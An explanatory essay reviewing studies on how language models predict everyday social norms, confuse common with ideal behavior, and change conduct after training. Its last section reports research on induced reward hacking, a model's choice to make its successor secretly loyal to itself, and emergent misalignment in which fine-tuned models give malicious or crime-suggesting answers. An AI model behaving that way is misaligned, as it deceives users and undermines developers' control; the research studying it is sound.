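In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues tested what models know about ordinary manners. They combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, flirting and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the resulting 555 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings.

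The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, and averaged its answers. They then measured how far these estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the real averages. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the last column of the table shows how the models compared when they were also limited to whole numbers.

| Model | Average error in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat using whole numbers |
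|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates followed the differences between scenarios most closely, explaining 91 percent of the variation in the real averages, compared with 89 percent for GPT-4.5. But GPT-5's average error was larger.

The models had an advantage because they predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because people rating appropriateness mostly report a shared standard. But a participant who knowingly disagreed with the majority would have counted as inaccurate. The published figures imply that ratings of the same scenario typically had a standard deviation of about two points, so one person's rating would usually differ from the average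 by roughly a point and a half.

The same researchers removed this advantage in a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models they tested still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if a behavior had to be either right or wrong, even though the question was about an average.

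Models may be good at this task because their training text combines the opinions of many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites researchers who describe models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing".

### Errors that the models share

The models often made the same mistakes. All four overestimated how appropriate Americans find kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points. All four also rated mumbling at the movies too low, between 1.0 and 1.9, while people gave it an average of 4.0. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did.

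Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books show more kissing in cinemas than real audiences would welcome. The word "mumble" is usually negative, but mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk at the movies. People who think of reading in church may picture hymns and scripture, while the models may have treated it as ignoring the service. These explanations are guesses, and the last one does not fit GPT-5, which overestimated how appropriate people find reading in church.

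Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from .29 to .60. Chance errors in the human averages would make the models seem wrong in the same direction, but with about 40 ratings per scenario, this could account for only a small part of the correlation. Agreement between several models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because their errors are not independent. In the follow-up, averaging several models' estimates hardly improved accuracy, whereas averaging several people's estimates improved it a great deal. People's errors differed from one another and from the models' errors, and a combination of people and models was the most accurate.

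### What accurate predictions leave open

A model that predicts an average rating of 1 for a behavior has estimated other people's disapproval. The estimate doesn't express the model's own disapproval or show how the model would act. The questions were also only about approval, so the results don't show whether a model would confuse approval of a behavior with how common it is.

An average rating can also hide disagreement. A rating of 4.5 might mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that half the population is appalled and the other half sees no problem. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) report in *Whose Norms?* that people within a single country often disagreed when judging situations, and they argue against treating a country as having one fixed norm.

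Strimling and colleagues conclude that models can learn norms from language alone, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of text, because all four models had also gone through post-training. Yu and colleagues' study makes it likely that much of the knowledge comes from the text used before post-training, but it tested broad moral concerns rather than everyday manners, such as how to behave on a bus.

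### Judging people who refuse to help

Models' own judgments can vary much more than their predictions of public opinion. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping another or refusing to. Each description included whether the person in need had a good or bad reputation, and the model had to decide which reputation the potential helper now deserved.

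Nearly all the models judged that helping a person in need who had a good reputation was good and that refusing was bad. They disagreed about helping or refusing people with bad reputations. Theorists of cooperation distinguish four norms for these cases. For each norm, the researchers simulated a population that used it to judge everyone, with all members sharing the same opinion of each person, and measured how often people helped.

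| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | How often people helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing. Within most families, newer and larger versions moved toward simple standing, so their judgments depended more on who was asking for help. But there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B was partway to shunning, while the later and larger Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging. Version and size changed together in many of these comparisons, so it is hard to tell which mattered. All 21 models are also old by now.

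Some models' verdicts varied with the gender or cultural background suggested by the names in the description, and even more with the kind of help someone needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the most consistent, and Grok 2 among the least.

The study did not ask people to judge the same cases, so it can't show which models departed from human norms. The models may differ partly because human writing supports more than one answer. It includes both advice to be generous to everyone and advice not to reward people who take advantage.

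No single norm was best in every simulation. When people formed their opinions privately and could disagree about who was good, stern judging led to almost no cooperation, while image score still produced a moderate amount. When the researchers told several models that their goal was to maximize cooperation, the models moved toward image score, which is a reasonable choice if opinions are private but a poor one if everyone shares them.

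The simulations assume that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdict. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people follow a model's advice in this way.

### Ninety societies

The prediction study covered only the United States, which people write about a great deal. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, the same survey used in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average rating of 150 scenarios in every society, on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5.

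If people in one society rate kissing in a park at 1 and people in another rate it at -1, a model might underestimate the difference or mistake which society is more accepting. The models made both errors. On average, they estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behavior, with average correlations between .23 and .33, where 1 would be perfect.

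The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper. Their accuracy was closely related to how often people named vulgarity as the main objection to a behavior. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. That would fit reporting bias, since travel writers have more reason to warn readers about kissing in public than about reading a newspaper. But the survey covered only 15 behaviors, so the explanation is tentative.

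All four models also rated behavior as less acceptable than the survey participants did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. We would expect this if people write mostly about conduct they dislike, as in the nail-clipping example, although post-training that encourages caution could have the same effect.

Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models identified the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the question named no society, the answers were closest to the models' own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four. In the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match. A user who doesn't mention a country may therefore get something like a model's idea of American manners.

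The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70 percent of a society's participants were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. The models were more accurate for richer and more developed societies, though most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how typical each society's norms were.

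A similar gap appears with broader values. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other societies.

### Norms in physical situations

Many rules about where to stand, when to step in and what to touch depend on details that people can see but seldom describe. In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the best answer is to reach dry ground first rather than step straight in or walk away.

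People chose both the right action and the right reason for it 92 percent of the time, and the best model did so 54 percent of the time. The researchers attributed over 70 percent of the models' errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. They had removed questions that a model could answer without the video, which made the test harder for models. The models they tested are also out of date.

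Newer tests still find weaknesses. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 12 systems to propose actions instead of choosing from a list. The systems often suggested something plausible but had trouble covering the full range of reasonable actions and connecting each one to the facts that supported it. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), five models answered questions about norms better when a story was presented as text than as images.

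Sometimes a norm determines what an instruction means. A robot that hears "Put the cup in the dishwasher" has to work out that the speaker means the dirty cup. *Where Norms and References Collide* tested models on instructions like this in cleaning, tidying and serving, and even the strongest model had trouble applying the norms consistently.

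## Do language models confuse the common with the ideal?

A language model that predicts well what people approve of might still confuse it with what people do. It might describe people as behaving the way they are supposed to (idealized description), or it might conclude that people should do something because most of them do it. Researchers have found several signs of idealized description, although some of these signs have other explanations. They have done little to test whether models assume that common behavior is right.

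### Averages, ideals and samples

Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of a normal amount often lies between the average and the ideal. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in the numbers language models produce. They asked three questions, in separate conversations, about each of 500 topics. For television, the questions were how many hours a person watches per day on average, how many would be ideal, and how many hours a person watches, with no mention of average or ideal. The researchers call the answer to the last question a sample and compare it to the first number that comes to a person's mind.

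The distance a sample has moved from the average toward the ideal can be written as a fraction:

shift = (average − sample) ÷ (average − ideal)

If a model gives an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5, the shift is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, which means the sample has moved two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. A shift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a negative shift means it has moved away from the ideal.

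GPT-4's samples were on the ideal side of the average for 304 of 444 topics, or 68 percent, where chance would give about half. Topics outside these 444 were excluded, mostly because their average and ideal were the same. The researchers also compared base models with their post-trained versions, and the table gives the share of topics on which the sample was on the ideal side.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
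|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

All of these shares except the first were significantly above half. The tendency therefore seems to begin with the text that models learn from, and post-training seems to strengthen it. In its summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) describes samples as leaning "overwhelmingly" toward the ideal. That is too strong, because even at the highest share, samples for more than a fifth of the topics leaned the other way.

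### The trouble with the number three

The individual answers raise a more serious doubt. Sivaprasad and colleagues list GPT-4's answers on 36 topics, which they took from a 2020 study in which Adam Bear and others asked people the same questions. The table shows six of the topics.

| Topic | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | GPT-4's sample | People's average | People's ideal | People's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
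| Hours of television per day | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Calories per day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 2,226 | 1,900 | 1,859 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 67 | 0 | 3.4 | 33 | 2.2 | 19.5 |
| Minutes on social media per day | 144 | 30 | 3.1 | 61 | 35 | 59 |
| Hours of sleep per night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Hours of exercise per week | 7.5 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 |

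Of GPT-4's 36 samples, 32 were between 2 and 6, whatever the topic, even though four calories a day is neither a typical nor an ideal intake. When the researchers removed the randomness from its answers, all 40 samples they list were between 2 and 4.

A habit of giving small numbers would look like a shift toward the ideal, because most of these topics are things that people should do less. A program that answered "3" to every question would land on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 topics, compared with 24 for GPT-4. The six topics on which more is better provide a fairer test. GPT-4's sample moved toward the ideal on only two of them, cups of coffee and loads of laundry, both of which had averages of about 2. On sleep and exercise, its sample moved away from the ideal, while people's samples moved toward it.

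Testing 500 topics doesn't remove the problem if the model has the same tendency on all of them. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. One list includes "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day", which could be a request for advice.

The habit would also explain why Sivaprasad and colleagues found no correlation between GPT-4's shifts on these topics and people's (-.02). They infer that GPT-4's ideals differ from human ones. Its stated ideals were indeed stricter, since it gave zero as the ideal for about half of the topics and people did so for only one. But if its samples were mostly small numbers that had little to do with the topic, its shifts would not match people's even if its ideals did.

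When the researchers asked directly for the average, GPT-4's estimates were sometimes more flattering than people's and sometimes less. Its estimate for cheating on exams was twice as high as people's. For drunk driving, it estimated about 1 percent of a city's population, while people estimated 11 percent.

### An invented hobby

Another experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues largely avoids these problems. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave models a list of 100 values for the hours people spent on it, averaging 45. Each value was followed by a grade from A+ to D-. In one version, the highest values got the best grades, and the text said doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible. In another, the lowest values got the best grades, and doctors warned of serious health risks. In a control version, values near the middle got the best grades. They then asked the models for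 either the average or a sample number to represent glubbing hours, and repeated each request many times.

| Amounts with the best grades | Average the model reported | Average of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Middle | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The model could calculate the average, but its samples shifted toward whatever the text described as good. A preference for small numbers can't explain this, since the samples rose when high numbers were best and didn't shift in the control version. The downward shift was much larger than the upward one, perhaps because a warning of serious health risks is stronger than a recommendation.

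Rewording the request made little difference. When told to make sure the sample followed the distribution, the model still gave samples that averaged 42.9 in the version that favored low numbers and 47.8 in the one that favored high numbers. In a similar experiment with 1,200 people, the first number that came to participants' minds also moved toward the ideal.

The effect did not appear in every model. Llama 3 70B shifted in both directions as expected, but Mistral's Mixtral gave samples slightly above the average even when low numbers were best.

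The glubbing experiment is good evidence that an ideal can affect which example a model chooses. It is weaker evidence that models describe typical behavior as closer to the ideal than it is, because picking 36 as a sample is different from stating that people typically glub for 36 hours. The model gives the correct average when asked for it. The ideal also concerned health, so the experiment doesn't show whether social approval has the same effect. Still, if someone asks a model to generate a thousand typical patients, those patients may have unusually good habits.

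The researchers also asked GPT-4 to act as a doctor and decide how many weeks patients with various symptoms would need before discharge. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its answer was on the ideal side of its separate estimate of the average recovery time. But in most of these cases the difference was half a week or less. For several serious conditions, it estimated an average of 12.5 weeks and chose 12, which may just be rounding. A doctor's decision also differs from a description of what usually happens.

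### Is a typical teacher an inspiring one?

Another test used short descriptions that Bear and Knobe had written for human participants. GPT-4 rated each one from 0 to 7 on how average it was, how ideal it was, and how good an example it was of its kind.

One description was of a high school teacher who captivates her students and inspires all of them to succeed. GPT-4 rated her 1.0 as an average teacher, 7.0 as an ideal one and 6.5 as a "prototypical" one. A teacher who basically knew the material but was boring to listen to got 4.5 as both an average and a prototypical teacher. For 39 of the 46 descriptions that the researchers could classify, the rating as prototypical was on the ideal side of the rating as average.

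Young children similarly picked the fastest cheetah as the most representative. But "a good example of a teacher" can mean a good teacher, and even "prototypical" can suggest a model for others to follow. GPT-4 rated the inspiring teacher as far from average, so it did not confuse her with a common one. Ideal examples were not always rated as typical, either. A pristine hospital with mountain views and a spa scored 7.0 as an ideal hospital but only 2.5 as a prototypical one.

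### Predicting what players will do

All of these experiments compare a model's answers with each other. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) instead compares models' predictions with what people actually did. It uses 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games.

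In a bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with each round. In a persuasion game, a seller told a buyer about a product's quality over 20 rounds, and the buyer had to decide whether to trust the seller. The other games were a price negotiation and two simple games that people played 10 times in a row, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other.

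The researchers gave each model the rules and a record of the game so far. They measured the probability it assigned to each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject", as the next word. Within each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated more closely with people's decisions won the comparison.

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers then ran two more tests without earlier rounds, one with simple games that people played only once and one with choices between two lotteries. The post-trained models usually won in both.

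| Decisions | Comparisons the base model won | Comparisons the post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Simple games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The counts leave out many pairs because the researchers dropped any comparison in which both models predicted poorly or either put too little probability on the possible decisions. Base models still won under every cutoff the researchers tried. They also won about five times as often as the post-trained models whether both received the same plain text or the format designed for the post-trained model. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not close the gap.

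The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, before there was any history, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to base models' 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also led in the first round of the negotiation and persuasion games, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training biases models toward conduct that people approve of. Raters prefer cooperative and fair replies, so a model trained on their preferences may predict that people will behave that way. But real players bluff and take revenge, especially after several rounds with the same opponent. On this account, post-trained models predict behavior well in a single round because people there act more as theory recommends.

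### What "normative" means in a game

Some evidence for this account concerns Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In the games that people played once, post-trained models' predictions correlated more closely with the equilibrium than base models' did (.41 versus .28), and people's choices followed it fairly well (.62).

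But the equilibrium is often not what people approve of. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to betray. Most people would think better of a player who cooperated. Economists call the equilibrium "normative" because it is what a self-interested player has reason to do, so a model whose predictions are close to it may have learned game theory rather than what people approve of. Post-trained models won most comparisons on one-shot dilemma games, 57 to 14, which is hard to explain if they simply expect people to behave well.

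The win counts also do not show which mistakes the losing models made. If post-trained models expect too much good behavior, they should overestimate how often players cooperate after a betrayal or trust a seller who has lied. But they would lose just as many comparisons if they expected too much revenge.

### Approval or a narrower range of answers?

Post-trained models may also predict people badly because they put nearly all their probability on one answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o target distributions, including one of 70 percent A and 30 percent B. When they asked it 200 times for a single random draw from that distribution, it answered A every time, though it gave the correct percentages when they asked it to describe the distribution.

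Error here is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, so 200 A's in a row have an error of 0.30 when the target is 70 percent A's. Across five such tasks, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52 for most ways of asking for single draws, but only 0.03 for descriptions of the distribution. Asking the model to reason step by step hardly helped, since it would still have to pick a random number at some point, and it couldn't do that either. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 percent of its answers, and from 1 to 10 it chose 7 in 97 percent. GPT-4's small numbers for calories and sleep may have a similar cause.

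Post-training made this failure worse in all three families of models that the researchers compared. They followed one model, OLMo 2, through each stage of its training:

| Stage of training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After training on examples of good replies | 0.32 |
| After training on preferences between replies | 0.41 |
| After training on rewards for correct results | 0.44 |

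Further training did not always make a model worse at drawing samples. A version of Qwen2.5, another base model, that was trained further on a great deal of computer code drew samples about as well as the original.

People have no moral preference between A and B, so approval of one kind of conduct can't explain these results. According to the theory that Shapira and colleagues cite, a common method of post-training makes the model's new probability for a reply proportional to its old probability times e^(reward ÷ β), where β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose a base model gives a 60 percent chance that a cheated player retaliates and a 40 percent chance that the player forgives. If forgiving earns one more point of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the weight of forgiving by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 83 percent. With equal rewards,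 the probabilities would stay at 60 and 40. So this formula can produce a bias toward approved conduct, but it doesn't explain why a neutral choice between A and B should go from 70 percent to 100, unless the training also rewards giving the most likely answer.

Applying the formula to the games requires another assumption. Raters mostly judge how an assistant replies to its users, so their preferences would distort predictions about a bargaining game only if the model used what it learned about its own replies when predicting what other people do.

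A narrower range could hurt predictions in the games because the researchers measured the probability of the next word. If people accept one kind of offer 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, a model that put nearly all its probability on "accept" in both cases would pick the more common decision each time but would not distinguish between the offers. The correlation could still be as high as before if the model assigned 99.9 percent to accepting the first offer and 98 percent to accepting the second.

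Narrowing alone does not explain why post-trained models predicted choices in lotteries and one-shot games better than base models did, since those tasks also required predicting how people's choices were divided. The history of earlier rounds must matter in some way. Players with a history may act less often in ways others would approve of, as Shapira and colleagues believe. Or base models may be better at continuing a pattern. A player who has turned down three offers will probably turn down a fourth, and a model trained only to continue text may give more weight to that record than one trained to be a helpful assistant. This would explain the change after the first round without assuming that post-trained models are biased toward good conduct. The researchers leave open which part of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

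Two checks would help decide between these accounts. The first is whether post-trained models' errors lean toward fair and cooperative decisions. The second is whether the models can accurately state what percentage of players would accept an offer. If they can, post-training has damaged how they produce single answers, not their information about people.

Opinion surveys suggest that it is partly both. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American surveys. When it answered as one imagined respondent at a time, its answers had an average error of 0.46 compared with the real results. When it estimated the whole distribution in one reply, the error was 0.22, which means that more than a fifth of the answers were still in the wrong place. The surveys are a better test of what a model has learned about people than the choice between A and B, where the prompt had already stated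 the distribution to be described.

The game study has other limits. The participants played against language models, usually without knowing it, and the researchers could use only models whose developers had released a base version. The base models' advantage grew with size, but only the developers can run the same comparison on the strongest current models.

### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six post-trained models with questions about both what people do and what is right. In each short scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes ranged from shoving someone in a hallway to an assault that put the victim in the hospital, and included fraud and burglary. The researchers used 1,296 prompts to ask "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"

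The models nearly always answered that reporting a crime was right, but much less often that people do report it, especially when the culprit was close to the witness or the crime was minor. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for a burglary, but that people don't, because loyalty may override the impulse to report.

The models answered that people would not report their friends, but also that keeping quiet is wrong, so they neither idealized people nor took common behavior as right. The study does not show how accurate their predictions were, because the models could answer only yes or no. A model that expected 10 percent of people to report a friend and one that expected 45 percent would both have answered "No".

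When the models were asked whether they themselves would report, their answers were closer to what they had called right than to what they expected people to do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* describes this as an inconsistency that could make models' advice insensitive. But it is consistent to think that most people would protect a friend and that they shouldn't. The answers would be a problem only if loyalty is a good reason to keep quiet, and the number of people who act on loyalty doesn't show whether it is.

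The researchers did not tell the models how common reporting was, so the study can't show whether that information would change the models' moral judgments. Such an effect is also unlikely to appear with serious crimes, because people's views of harmful behavior hardly changed when Deutchman and colleagues told them it was common.

### When most people take a precaution

The closest direct test comes from law. A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, and legal scholars disagree about whether "reasonable" means what people usually do or what they ought to do. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three experiments on ordinary people's legal judgments, using language models in place of the human participants.

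In one experiment, on negligence, Arbel found that models, like people, gave more weight to what others do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, although textbooks teach the opposite. Each judgment came from a separate session, so a model could not adjust its answer to match one from another condition.

This suggests that how common a precaution is can affect how a model judges someone who doesn't take it, but it is less clear that the models made a mistake. If most people take a precaution, it is probably useful and easy to take, and others may be relying on it, so someone who skips it may really be more careless. The law also treats custom as evidence of reasonable care. In a 1932 case about tugboats that carried no working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that in most cases "reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but added that common prudence is never strictly the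 measure of reasonable prudence. The court held the owners responsible even though few tugboats had radios.

The models may also have been reproducing how people judge negligence, which Arbel wanted to learn because courts could use that information. Arbel reports that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. Their ratings exaggerate some effects and shrink others, so the size of the effect in models is a poor guide to its size in people.

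### A test with an invented group

Roberts and colleagues tested children with invented groups whose habits were harmless and arbitrary. No published study appears to have given language models this kind of test. It would avoid most of the difficulties with negligence, because there is no safety reason to eat one kind of berry rather than another.

The researcher would need new names, since models have probably read about Hibbles and Glerks. In each session, the researcher would describe a group, say that 10, 50 or 90 percent of its members eat a certain berry, and ask only one question, so that the model could not make its answers consistent with each other.

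| Question | What it would mean if the answer changed with the percentage |
|---|---|
| How many members eat this berry? | The model has understood the description |
| Does the group have a rule about which berry to eat? | The model infers a norm from frequency |
| Would members object if someone ate another berry? | The model infers disapproval from frequency |
| Is it wrong for a member to eat another berry? | The model may be treating what is common as right |

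Even the last question is ambiguous, because a model's answer might mean only that eating the berry is wrong by the group's standards. Some sessions should therefore state that the group has no rule and that nobody minds what others eat. If the model still judged the unusual eater more harshly when 90 percent of the group ate the usual berry, its judgment could not reflect an inferred rule. Other sessions could explain that only one kind of berry grows nearby. The habit would then be poor evidence of a rule, and a careful learner would be less inclined to infer one.

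The researcher should also vary the behavior, since models, like people, may respond differently depending on whether the behavior is harmful, unfair or merely unconventional. The researcher could also compare "90 percent of them eat this berry" with the generic "They eat this berry", because the studies with children could not separate the effect of generic wording from the effect of naming a group.

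Post-trained models would probably answer that people may eat whatever they like. But developers train assistants to tolerate harmless differences, so a model could give this answer even if it had earlier learned to treat what is common as right. The researcher would have to test base models too, for example by having them continue a story in which one member of the group picks the unusual berry and another starts to speak.

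## What happens when a model treats examples as a guide to its own conduct?

A language model acts by predicting text, just as it does when it describes people. When someone asks an assistant for help, the model writes what it has learned an assistant would write. Learning how AI systems behave can therefore change the model's own behavior, even if it never concludes that it ought to behave that way. Examples of bad conduct and the opinions of other agents can also change its behavior.

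### Reading about AI systems

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether a model would cheat more after training on text saying that models like it cheat. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers had a model write two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In one set, Claude often reward hacks, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed the behavior but contained no examples of it.

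After training base models on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one, the researchers gave them tasks that invited reward hacking, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. Before this training, the largest model in one series reward hacked in 4.7 percent of its answers. The rate rose to 9.1 percent after training on the cheating documents and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the honest ones. A separate model's rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent with the cheating documents and fell to 2.9 percent with the honest ones. In each of two other models, one of these shifts did not occur.

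Outside these tasks, models trained on the first set also adjusted their political answers to suit the user more often. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects and weakened the others. The training also used far more documents about one habit of one assistant than a model would normally read.

This is a case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model's behavior reflects information from its training text that does not appear in the prompt. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Meinke and Evans found that training on statements of fact could change what models did.

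Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch so they could control nearly all the AI-related text in the training data. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a serious choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

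The researchers then gave each base model questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI system's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions matched by the documents | Questions without matching documents |
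|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good conduct had a large effect, which carried over to situations they did not cover. The evidence that descriptions of bad conduct make a model worse is weaker. The model trained on those descriptions chose the bad action 51 percent of the time, about what random choice would produce, and the added documents made no difference on the unmatched questions. After post-training, that model behaved somewhat better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to train away. The comparison with the model trained on little text about AI is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

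The benefit of the good documents lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained only one of each kind. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

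A person can expect others to cheat without cheating. Expectation and behavior are much closer in a model that acts as an assistant, because it acts by predicting what the assistant will do. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. The model could therefore produce these results without inferring that AI systems have a rule, or approving of one. This is closer to copying a descriptive norm, as drivers did when they littered in a littered garage. The documents in which the AI behaved well also explained why it rejected the bad action, so reasons may have contributed as well as descriptions.

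### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads to bad conduct in general.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Copies trained on incorrect answers gave many misaligned answers. One trained on bad car advice suggested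 crimes to a user who needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct answers did not behave this way.

Training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 percent, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Training a misaligned model on harmless answers can reverse the change. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 200 such examples were enough to realign a model that had been trained on insecure code.

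If a model inferred only a rule from the car advice, the obvious rule would be to give bad advice about cars. The examples don't mention crime, so the model must also have used something it had learned earlier about what kind of assistant gives such advice.

Even training on unusual tastes can have this effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to state unpopular preferences in art, music and similar subjects, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained to state popular preferences did not. This resembles how people associate the common with the moral and treat the uncommon as a sign of something bad. But the researchers had asked for some preferences that sounded controversial, so the model may have learned to be provocative rather than to connect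 rare tastes with wrongdoing.

### Changing the lesson with one sentence

Betley and colleagues had also found that training on insecure code did less damage to a model's conduct when the examples had an educational purpose. Tan and colleagues developed a more general method, inoculation prompting. Before training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, leaving the examples otherwise unchanged, and they remove the instruction after training.

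They first tried this on a harmless case, training models on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinarily, a model trained on these answers learns both habits. But when the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When they instead trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with an instruction to write in capitals, then removed the instruction, it wrote Spanish without capitals in at least 96 percent of its answers.

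The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, models trained with the instruction and tested without it gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the examples alone. A similar instruction saying only that users often ask for code did not help, so the instruction had to describe the behavior.

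The researchers think inoculation works by making the examples less surprising. Training raises the score of the word that came next, and the increase is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model had already given that word. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1 percent, the increase is proportional to 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised that probability to 95 percent, the increase is proportional to 0.05, about a twentieth as large. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish in general.

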